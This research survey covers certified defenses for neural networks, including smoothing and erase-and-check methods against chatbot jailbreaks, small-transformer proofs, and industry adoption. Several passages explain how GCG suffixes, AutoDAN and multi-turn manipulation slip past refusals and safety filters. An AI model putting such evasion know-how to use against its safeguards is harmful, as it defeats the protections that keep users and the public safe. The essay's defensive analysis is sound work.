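Limiting the attacker to small changes is also harder to justify for language models than for images. Someone who alters a photograph usually wants to hide the change, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot writes the whole prompt and has nobody to hide it from. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the added text can be longer than the harmful request. Their main example is GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when appended to a request.

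A chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a proof that its exact words stay the same would be little use. Researchers therefore reduce the output to two classes, refusing and complying, and try to prove that an attack can't turn a refusal into compliance.

### Voting over incomplete texts

*RS-Del* (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to sequences by deleting random parts of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise. *CERT-ED* (2024) extended the method to text classifiers with more than two classes. The system deletes each token with a fixed probability and classifies what is left. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a majority vote.

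If the deletion rate is 90% and an attacker inserts r tokens, the deletions remove all of the attacker's tokens with probability 0.9^r, leaving an incomplete copy of the original. A class that had 99% of the votes therefore keeps at least 0.99 × 0.9^r of them. That is 53% after six insertions and 47% after seven, so the certificate covers six. Similar reasoning for deletions and substitutions shows that it covers any six edits. At a deletion rate of 50%, one inserted token could cut the guaranteed share to just under half, so there would be no certificate.

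High deletion rates suit only long texts. At a 90% rate, a 300-word review keeps about 30 words, which may be enough to tell whether the writer liked the hotel, but a ten-word question keeps only about one. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the rate with length so that about the same number of tokens remains. Keeping 20 tokens on average means deleting 90% of a 200-token text and 98% of a 1,000-token text. At 98%, an attacker who substitutes up to 33 tokens cannot change a prediction that has 99% of the votes. Their proof also covers attacks that change the text's length, and therefore its deletion rate.

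Huang and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classification, with four tasks that included rating reviews and detecting spam. They used 5,000 incomplete copies of each text. Clean accuracy was at most two points below that of earlier methods with a fixed rate, and the average certified radius was over 50% larger. They also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With about 50,000 possible tokens, each additional edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by a million or more, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to roughly five extra edits.

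In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues applied a similar idea to jailbreaks of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. Their system makes 100,000 copies of the prompt, hides a random 30% of the user's tokens in each, leaves the application's own instructions intact, and takes a vote between refusing and complying. They report an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens, far above their figures for other defenses.

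That guarantee is not valid. If an attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies contain it, so a model that reacts to that token can get the majority vote wrong. The theorem requires the margin between the vote shares to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a copy omits every changed token, but the proof gives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1. A valid certificate of this kind requires hiding more than half of the tokens. Hiding 90% could cover up to six changed tokens, but the model then scored only 34% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gets 25%. The error in the theorem does not affect the measured results, in which GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

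### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, needs no vote. It uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

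If an attacker appends eight tokens to a harmful request, erasing the last eight tokens recovers the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the eight tokens are. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack.

The method can also cover a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, or single tokens scattered through it, but it then has to check many more versions. The table gives the number of checks, with the attacker's tokens included in the prompt's length.

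| Attacker's tokens | Maximum number | Checks for 50 tokens | Checks for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block at the end | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| A block anywhere | 20 | 811 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | 2 | 1,276 | 5,051 |
| Scattered | 6 | 18 million | 1.3 billion |

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, and another by training DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, the Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of 520 prompts and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set, so these are the certified accuracies. A filter alone offers no such protection. Adding 12 tokens generated by GCG reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

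More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would reject about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 56% after 811. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. Kumar and colleagues tested the Llama 2 version on inserted blocks of only up to 12 tokens because it became less accurate and slower as the blocks got longer. DistilBERT, which they had also trained on partly erased harmless prompts, still passed 98.3% at 30 tokens and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for six scattered tokens took it 28 seconds, on prompts that were evidently short.

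The erase-and-check guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter recognizes without an adversarial suffix. An attacker who words a harmful request so that the filter passes it doesn't need a suffix, and erase-and-check gives no protection against that.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix often made the attack fail. Its defense makes up to about 20 copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and sends them all to the chatbot. A judge program marks each response as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the responses in the majority.

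Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Randomly swapping characters in more than six copies of each prompt cut both rates below 1%. Changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defense also works through an ordinary query interface, so Robey and colleagues could run it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It only halved the GPT-4 success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses ordinary language.

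The guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. In Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Swapping 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, the attack fails on about 78% of the copies, and a vote over ten copies produces a refusal about 99% of the time. If k is 12, the attack fails on only about 9% of the copies, and the vote produces a refusal about 0.1% of the time.

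The value of k depends on the attack, so the defender can't choose it. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters change, using the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success rates fell steadily as more characters changed but never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3% when the changes are scattered and at 4.3% when they are consecutive. They propose a weaker assumption, under which a small share ε of the copies with at least k changes may still succeed. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, they calculate that ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of refusal. But those values come from measurements of GCG on one model, and PAIR would need a larger k.

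A 2026 successor has the same gap. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each scrambled copy by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it before the chatbot reads it. They prove that a vote over N copies refuses with a probability of at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with a probability of at least

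1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For a 95% guarantee, it is enough for the model to refuse perturbed copies of an attack prompt 89% of the time when the defense uses ten copies, or 62% of the time when it uses 100. But nobody knows the refusal rate for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images limits how far any attack within a given radius can lower the vote share. SmoothLLM and its successor have no such limit, so their guarantees hold only for attacks that behave like the ones already measured.

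### Defining a harmful answer

Every certificate against jailbreaks needs a rule for what counts as harmful, but no formal definition exists. Robey and colleagues call this judgment "oftentimes subjective" and assume access to a function that makes it. In practice, the function may search for a phrase such as "Sure, here's how to", query another language model, or run a trained classifier.

The mathematics doesn't account for these judges' mistakes. When Robey and colleagues scrambled prompts heavily, the chatbot often replied that the question contained unrelated words and symbols. Several standard judges are known to count that harmless reply as a jailbreak. Erase-and-check has a similar problem with prompts, because it treats whatever its Llama 2 filter flags as harmful, and the filter flags a prompt unless the model's reply contains text such as "Not harmful".

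People mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a panda, so test images have usable labels. But whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what came earlier in the conversation. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite research in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points. A limit on edits to a single prompt doesn't cover such attacks.

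### Certificates for a narrower task

Certification is easier when the model chooses from a fixed set of answers and the attacker's options are known. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B to recognize attacks in network traffic. A program describes each connection with numbers, such as packet counts and port numbers, and turns them into text for the model. Li adds Gaussian noise only to the 14 to 27 numbers that a remote attacker can set directly, so the certificates from Cohen and colleagues' theorem cover changes to those numbers but not arbitrary changes to the text.

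Having few features makes the required radius much smaller. To cover a change of up to 5% of the range in each of 14 features, the ℓ2 radius only has to be 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. For an ImageNet photograph, it would have to be 0.05 × 388, or about 19. On two of three datasets, the models certified 55% to 100% of the test connections at the 5% limit, using 220 model calls per connection. Without training on noisy examples, certified accuracy was only 14% to 57%. On the third dataset, it was at most 24% until Li trained on more noisy copies, which raised it to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 69% for Qwen3-8B.

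These are among the largest language models with certificates that hold for every attack within the stated limit. Smoothing sets no maximum model size, but making hundreds or thousands of calls per answer takes a lot of compute on a large model. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC, their certificate that needs less compute, for language models, but its guarantee holds only on average. Methods that analyze the network's layers face a more basic problem than compute, partly because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers that track whole sets of inputs have not scaled to pretrained transformers, even for proofs about outputs alone.

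### Proofs about very small transformers

Another line of research tries to prove how accurate a model is over all its inputs, instead of how stable it is around one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,000 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Here, the model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most.

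The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use an explanation of the model's algorithm to check far fewer cases, and assume that every part of the model the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
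| Use more of the learned algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs guarantee little because they leave many small effects unexplained. In the real model these effects behave like noise and mostly do no harm, but the proof has to assume they combine in the most damaging way. For some of the shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy is below 0.001%. Interval bounds on deep networks become useless for a similar reason.

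Later researchers have proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition and other group operations, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). The paper identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models, and explores building proofs from features that a second network extracts automatically. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about small circuits inside a transformer, such as whether a circuit always makes the same decision as a short program. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

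### What developers rely on instead

Chatbot developers mostly defend against jailbreaks with methods they can test but cannot prove to work. They train models to refuse harmful requests, often using human feedback, and run separate classifiers over prompts and answers. Testers then search for prompts that get through, and developers use the results to improve the training and the classifiers.

Lin and colleagues observe that training on human feedback prevents obviously inappropriate answers to direct requests but that jailbreaks can bypass it. New attacks have also bypassed filters, as they did early defenses for image classifiers. Filters that reject prompts that look like gibberish worked well against GCG's suffixes, but attackers then developed AutoDAN, which writes natural-sounding text that gets past them.

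## Who uses certified defenses?

Few companies, if any, seem to use certified defenses in their products. The evidence is indirect, because companies often keep their security measures private and no public register lists which models have certified defenses.

Even researchers who work on certified defenses report little use of them. Mangal and colleagues defend the research and would benefit from citing a successful deployment, but they concede that adoption is low. Cullen and colleagues write in a 2025 position paper that certification projects have remained at "low levels of technology readiness", meaning they are closer to laboratory prototypes than to working products.

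### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations for Microsoft, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each one they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security. Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models, and three said they did protect them. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. When asked which attack would hurt most, ten organizations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two chose adversarial examples.

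Ten of these organizations bought machine learning as a ready-made service, and only two built their systems from scratch. A customer of such a service can't retrain the model, which rules out certified training and Lipschitz-limited layers. Randomized smoothing works on a model whose internals are hidden, but the customer would have to pay for every noisy copy of an input. Some organizations expected the provider to deal with attacks.

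For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, mostly recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to learn why defenses against adversarial attacks were lacking. Only one had ever put a defense in place, and nearly half had not heard of the attacks. Many said they would look for a ready-made package, but none knew of one.

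The participants described several obstacles, including projects too short to leave time for security work. One participant, at a defense contractor, estimated that the necessary specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not give up accuracy because errors cost it money, though others thought clients would accept some loss of accuracy if an attack could make the project fail. Responsibility was also unclear, because model builders and security teams rarely worked together and several people assumed the job belonged to someone else. One participant believed that attackers needed access to his company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but its public interface was enough to expose the model.

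Both studies' figures cover defenses of any kind, so they set an upper limit on the use of certified defenses. If the answers were accurate, at most one of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants and at most three of the 25 organizations in the Microsoft study could have used a certified defense.

Such a count may miss some protection. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight people mentioned a measure that helps against attacks on models, but many had built it into their systems without thinking of it as security. People are unlikely to overlook a certified defense in this way, because it requires special training or many extra runs of the model.

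The Microsoft study left out startups and drew mostly on the United States and Europe, and freelancers may not be typical of the field. Neither sample is much evidence about the few companies that train the largest models. Newer evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals and recruited some of them at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a background in cybersecurity worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

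### What real attackers do

A company has little reason to buy protection against small perturbations if nobody attacks it with them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) urged researchers to build threat models around what attacks and defenses cost. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, according to Apruzzese's conference slides. They also obtained data from a deep-learning phishing detector that a security company used daily. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real attackers get past such systems with simple tactics.

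An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so companies like theirs could miss one. Mink and colleagues also list real attacks on deployed models, including one in which criminals fooled the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate its customers. Attackers do evade models, but there is little sign that they use the tiny changes that certificates cover.

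*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, supports this view. Twenty-four of them said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and three of those concerned evasion, which means fooling a trained model with altered inputs. Two of the three were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted were deliberate. In the third, job seekers spammed a system to improve their chances. The other reports described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, or were too vague to classify.

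Respondents who thought evasion was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to the input data (11 replies), that the attack didn't apply to their use of the model (10), or that nobody would bother (7). Some of these opinions may be as mistaken as the belief about internal systems above.

In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% gave third parties access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attacker needs. The share was 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Companies tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. Of 11 published attacks that work by querying a hidden model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit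 in that range. The figures exclude employees and clients, who often have more access, and about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the access questions.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients or freely query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change each one independently. The paper argues that changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient attacks, and that most defenses against gradient attacks offer too little benefit to justify their drawbacks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known intruder has used gradients, so it adds no new evidence about incidents.

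A certificate covers any change within its radius, whether or not the attacker computed gradients to find it. But simple tactics often make large changes. If a phisher covers a logo of 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each color value by half the brightness range, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 43, whereas typical certified radii are around 0.5. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) called it unclear how the standard threat model applies to real deployments.

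### Where formal guarantees have found a place

Formal proofs about neural networks have made more progress in control, where a small network steers a machine. The mathematics is the same as in certified defenses, but the purpose is usually to rule out dangerous behavior in ordinary operation, with no attacker involved.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice came from a very large lookup table, and researchers trained 45 small networks as an experimental replacement. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and chooses among five pieces of advice. These are the 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex. They checked, for example, that the network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks have since become a standard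 research test for verification programs, but this is not evidence that any aircraft flies with them.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to prove such properties with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that many researchers use to score certified image classifiers. The user describes the controller and the machine it steers as one function, which takes the machine's present state and returns its next state. The verifier can then support several kinds of proof:

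- *Reachability.* Starting from a box of possible states, the verifier computes a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating the step shows where the machine could be later on.
- *Stability.* The designer supplies a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the machine must approach the target. Suppose the state is a single number x and the controller shrinks it to 0.8x at each step. With V = x², the value drops to 0.64x², so the machine settles at zero.
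- *Safety.* A barrier function separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, and the verifier proves that the machine can't cross from one side to the other.

For a neural controller, the verifier must prove an inequality for every state in a region. It uses branch and bound again, but splits the region into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. This works well when the state consists of a few numbers. Cutting two ranges into 100 parts each gives 10,000 boxes, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. Cutting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into 100 parts would give 100^3,072 boxes.

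In control, there is also no need to decide which perturbations matter, because the region is the set of states that the machine might be in. But the proof applies to a model of the machine, so it doesn't guarantee that a drone will be stable if the drone responds to its motors differently from the model. Li and colleagues write for researchers and engineers who design controllers, and the state in their introductory examples is only one or two numbers. They note a growing demand for such proofs in safety-critical systems, but that demand doesn't show that any product uses a verified controller.

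Standards bodies and regulators have begun to address these methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods, using a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included randomized smoothing and formal verification among the defenses against evasion in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It judged that verification had significant potential but was limited by poor scaling, heavy computation and the narrow range of operations it supports. None of these documents requires companies to certify their models, and the existence of a standard does not show that anyone uses the method.

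Certificates are harder to fit into broader security standards. Cullen and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for information security, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk both call for continuous monitoring of many kinds of risk. A small organization might satisfy an auditor by recording its certificates, but a larger one would need to decide what staff should do when a certificate is missing.

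### The case for continuing

Mangal and colleagues defend certified robustness on three levels, beginning with robustness itself. They argue that a model that changes its answer because of a meaningless change relies on something a person would consider irrelevant, like a model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They doubt that larger models and more training data will fix this, since adversarial examples lie outside the natural images that training data come from, and the largest models are still vulnerable to them. They also cite work on machines that steer by camera, in which a more accurate vision model led to stronger safety proofs for the whole system.

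They also defend the norm-bounded threat model, though they accept the main complaints that it is too weak, because real attackers don't obey a norm limit, and too strong, because it lets the attacker adjust every input value. They call resistance to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement, since a model that fails on imperceptible changes can hardly be safe in a security-critical role. Researchers have also adapted the methods to other changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel. A more natural measure of similarity would probably require a second neural network, and an attacker could fool both networks together.

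Finally, they argue that proofs end the race between attackers and defenders. They distinguish certification during training, when testing a finished model, and on each input while the system is running. A running system can reject an input it can't certify or pass it to a person. They consider only Lipschitz-limited networks fast enough for this, because verifying even a small ordinary network after training could take five minutes per input. They admit that an attacker could make the system less useful by causing the check to fail.

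The minimal-requirement argument shows that certified robustness would be worth having, but not that a company should adopt it now. Blocking small changes does little to stop an attacker who can make large ones. Mangal and colleagues themselves say there has been relatively little study of whether a robust model makes the larger system around it secure.

### The case that certificates may mislead

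Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet provide security and might even reduce it. Wrong answers can be certified too, so they conclude that an operator can rely only on the absence of a certificate, which marks an input as worth a closer look.

They worry about words such as "guarantee" and "certified" as much as about the mathematics. A manager who hears that a model is certified may see no need for other protection, and the result would be "security theater". They also think that researchers give potential users too little information. Papers seldom compare the memory, time and parallel hardware that different methods need, and the verification competition that does compare them leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Most tests use the same few image collections. A radius of 2 also means little to a user who doesn't know whether the nearest image of another class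 is 1 or 100 away.

They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that a false sense of safety can draw effort away from better measures. Some also object that the methods are still meant for experts, to which they respond that people without technical training will eventually rely on them. They don't ask researchers to stop, but they want certificates to be given only to trusted users, treated as one signal among several, and accompanied by well-tested open code, as privacy tools now are.

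They don't measure how many users were misled, and there can't have been many because so few people use certified defenses. Overconfidence is still plausible. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts assumed popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attacks, and Mink and colleagues found practitioners who thought ordinary security measures protected their models.

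Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it has a certificate of radius ε, an input it answers is not an adversarial example. Their proof assumes that an attacker never alters an input by more than ε. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked, but they grant that the answer is stable under that assumption. Both are right, and they disagree about whether an operator can rely on the assumption. An engineer may know the largest error of a sensor, but a website that accepts photographs from strangers has no originals to compare them with and can't limit how far they have been altered.

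### Why companies do without them

Companies don't use certified defenses mainly because there is little demand for robustness of any kind. If weak guarantees or heavy computation were the main obstacle, companies would presumably turn to less demanding defenses without proofs, such as adversarial training, which adds no computation when a model runs. Yet 20 of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study had no defense at all. Participants learned new skills mainly when a project, a client or a degree required it, and these requirements almost never covered attacks on models.

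The threat model matters most for companies that do face attackers. The operator of a phishing detector has good reason to want robustness, but a proof that covers only faint changes to an image doesn't stop a phisher from redesigning the page. Certificates could be more useful for other kinds of data. Grosse and colleagues found in their 2023 survey that industry datasets often have fewer features than those in security research, and fewer features make useful certificates easier to get, as with Li's network-traffic classifiers.

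The computation that smoothing requires is an obstacle, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say it often makes the certificates impractical to deploy. But Lipschitz-limited networks need only one run and don't seem to be used either, so computation can't be the whole explanation. These networks lose far more accuracy than smoothing does, which is a bigger problem for many companies.

Whether a certified defense is worth its loss of accuracy depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. The best smoothed ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5 classifies 82.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.6% without smoothing, and certifies 71.1%. For a rough calculation, suppose that attacks within the radius always fool the ordinary classifier and that every error does equal harm. The defense is then guaranteed to reduce total errors only if more than about 7.5% of inputs are attacks. If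 an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for reducing total harm falls to about one input in 1,200. A bank that checks identities might see that many attacks, but a company that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly won't.

Chatbots are a useful test of why certified defenses are rarely used, because their developers face constant jailbreak attempts and clearly need protection. Yet these developers rely mostly on defenses without proofs. Weak guarantees and an unsuitable threat model are enough to explain that choice.

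## Did review by attack favor certified defenses?

Researchers have kept publishing and improving certified defenses for almost a decade, though hardly anyone deploys them. They may have done so because the field judges a defense by trying to break it. A defense without a proof fails as soon as one attack works, but a certified defense has a theorem that rules out every attack in the threat model, even if the radius is tiny and the accuracy poor. Certified defenses would then pass review even if they weren't useful, and researchers would put more work into them than their practical value justified.

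This explanation holds only if attacks eliminated uncertified defenses but not certified ones, and certified papers therefore got through review more easily. Researchers must also have refined certified defenses in ways that did little for users.

### Re-testing published defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested the nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that offered no certificates and claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model. It left out two defenses with proofs, including Raghunathan and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, and a third that claimed robustness only against attackers who can't see inside the model.

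Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's error fastest. These defenses made the gradient useless, which stopped the attacks without making the network robust. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding. With this and similar techniques they broke six defenses completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

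Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. They picked defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and stated no rule about certified ones. They wanted to check whether the original evaluations had been adequate, so they were unlikely to choose a defense whose evaluation is a proof. Their attacks defeated all 13, and they reported every defense they had initially selected.

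The table shows four of the defenses that the two groups broke, all on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

| Defense | Re-tested by | Accuracy under attack, as published | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
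| k-Winners-Take-All, a new activation function, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes, a group of networks that vote | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |

Attacks at least partly broke 20 of the 22 defenses in the two studies. This is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defenses, because Tramèr and colleagues did not choose theirs at random.

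A defense could be broken even if its paper contained proofs. One of the 13 papers proposed a new training loss and included many proofs, which Tramèr and colleagues judged "mostly unrelated to the actual defense proposal". Their attack cut the defense's accuracy to below 0.5%. Only a theorem about the model's answers rules out attacks within the threat model.

In a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini named adversarial training and certified defenses as two ideas that had survived. Attacks had therefore broken most other defenses but not certified ones. Adversarial training, however, also survived, without a proof and with stronger results. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Raghunathan and colleagues' proof covered a network with one hidden layer on the much easier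 task of classifying digits.

### What conference reviewers did

All 22 re-tested papers had passed peer review, and the effective attacks came after acceptance. In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020), who took part in both studies, estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received 50 to 100 submissions proposing defenses. He thought there were too few qualified reviewers for that many, so some broken defenses would be accepted by luck.

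Finding such failures didn't always impress reviewers either. Carlini's slides quote a reviewer who criticized an attack paper for using existing techniques to break defenses. If reviewers wanted new attack methods, researchers had less reason to re-test defenses that known methods could break.

Carlini also complained that reviewers rejected defenses, including some good papers, for having modest results or a narrow threat model. Certified defenses usually have both, so this habit should have hurt them. Reviewers may have been more forgiving when a paper had a theorem, but neither re-testing study covered rejected papers, so they can't show whether this happened.

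The threat of attack may have influenced authors more than reviewers. Carlini pointed out that researchers who spend six months on a defense have little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that nobody publishes. Certified work removes this conflict, because tightening a proof raises the certified accuracy and makes the paper better. Researchers who didn't want their work broken therefore had a reason to move to certified defenses, whatever reviewers preferred.

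*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a review of smoothing, reports that new attacks kept making uncertified defenses obsolete, "shifting the focus to certification-based defenses". Review by attack could have favored certified defenses in this way, but the paper is summarizing the field's history and gives no count of papers or researchers.

### Certified defenses on the main leaderboard

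If judging defenses by attack favored certified ones, they should do well on a leaderboard that tests models with attacks. The best known is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

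Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The model does the same calculation every time it sees the same input.
- The model doesn't run an optimization procedure while classifying.

The rules keep out defenses that defeat standard attacks without being more robust, like most of those Athalye and colleagues broke. The ban on randomness also excludes randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can produce certificates and that their rules may bias the leaderboard. They promise to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded models.

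Lipschitz-limited networks and networks trained with interval bounds can meet the conditions, but their proofs don't count toward their ranking. Croce and colleagues chose not to measure certified accuracy because it often greatly underestimates robustness, while accuracy under attack is usually closer to the true value. In 2021 the top model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 92.2% of clean images correctly and 66.6% under attack. The MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues attacked at the same limit scored 54.3% and 38.1%. The field's main ranking by attack therefore excludes smoothing and puts other certified defenses far below adversarial training.

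Certified defenses have their own rankings. Li and colleagues built a benchmark and leaderboard for them, with an open toolbox that covers over 20 verification and training methods. Researchers can therefore claim the best certified result without beating any uncertified defense. Separate rankings protect certified defenses from an unfavorable comparison, and would do so even if nobody tried to break defenses.

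### What certified papers compete on

Papers on certified defenses mostly compete on certified accuracy at a few standard radii on the same few image datasets. Cullen and colleagues criticized the lack of comparisons between families of methods and of the computation they require. They note that publishing conventions focused on state-of-the-art results make such comparisons harder to pursue.

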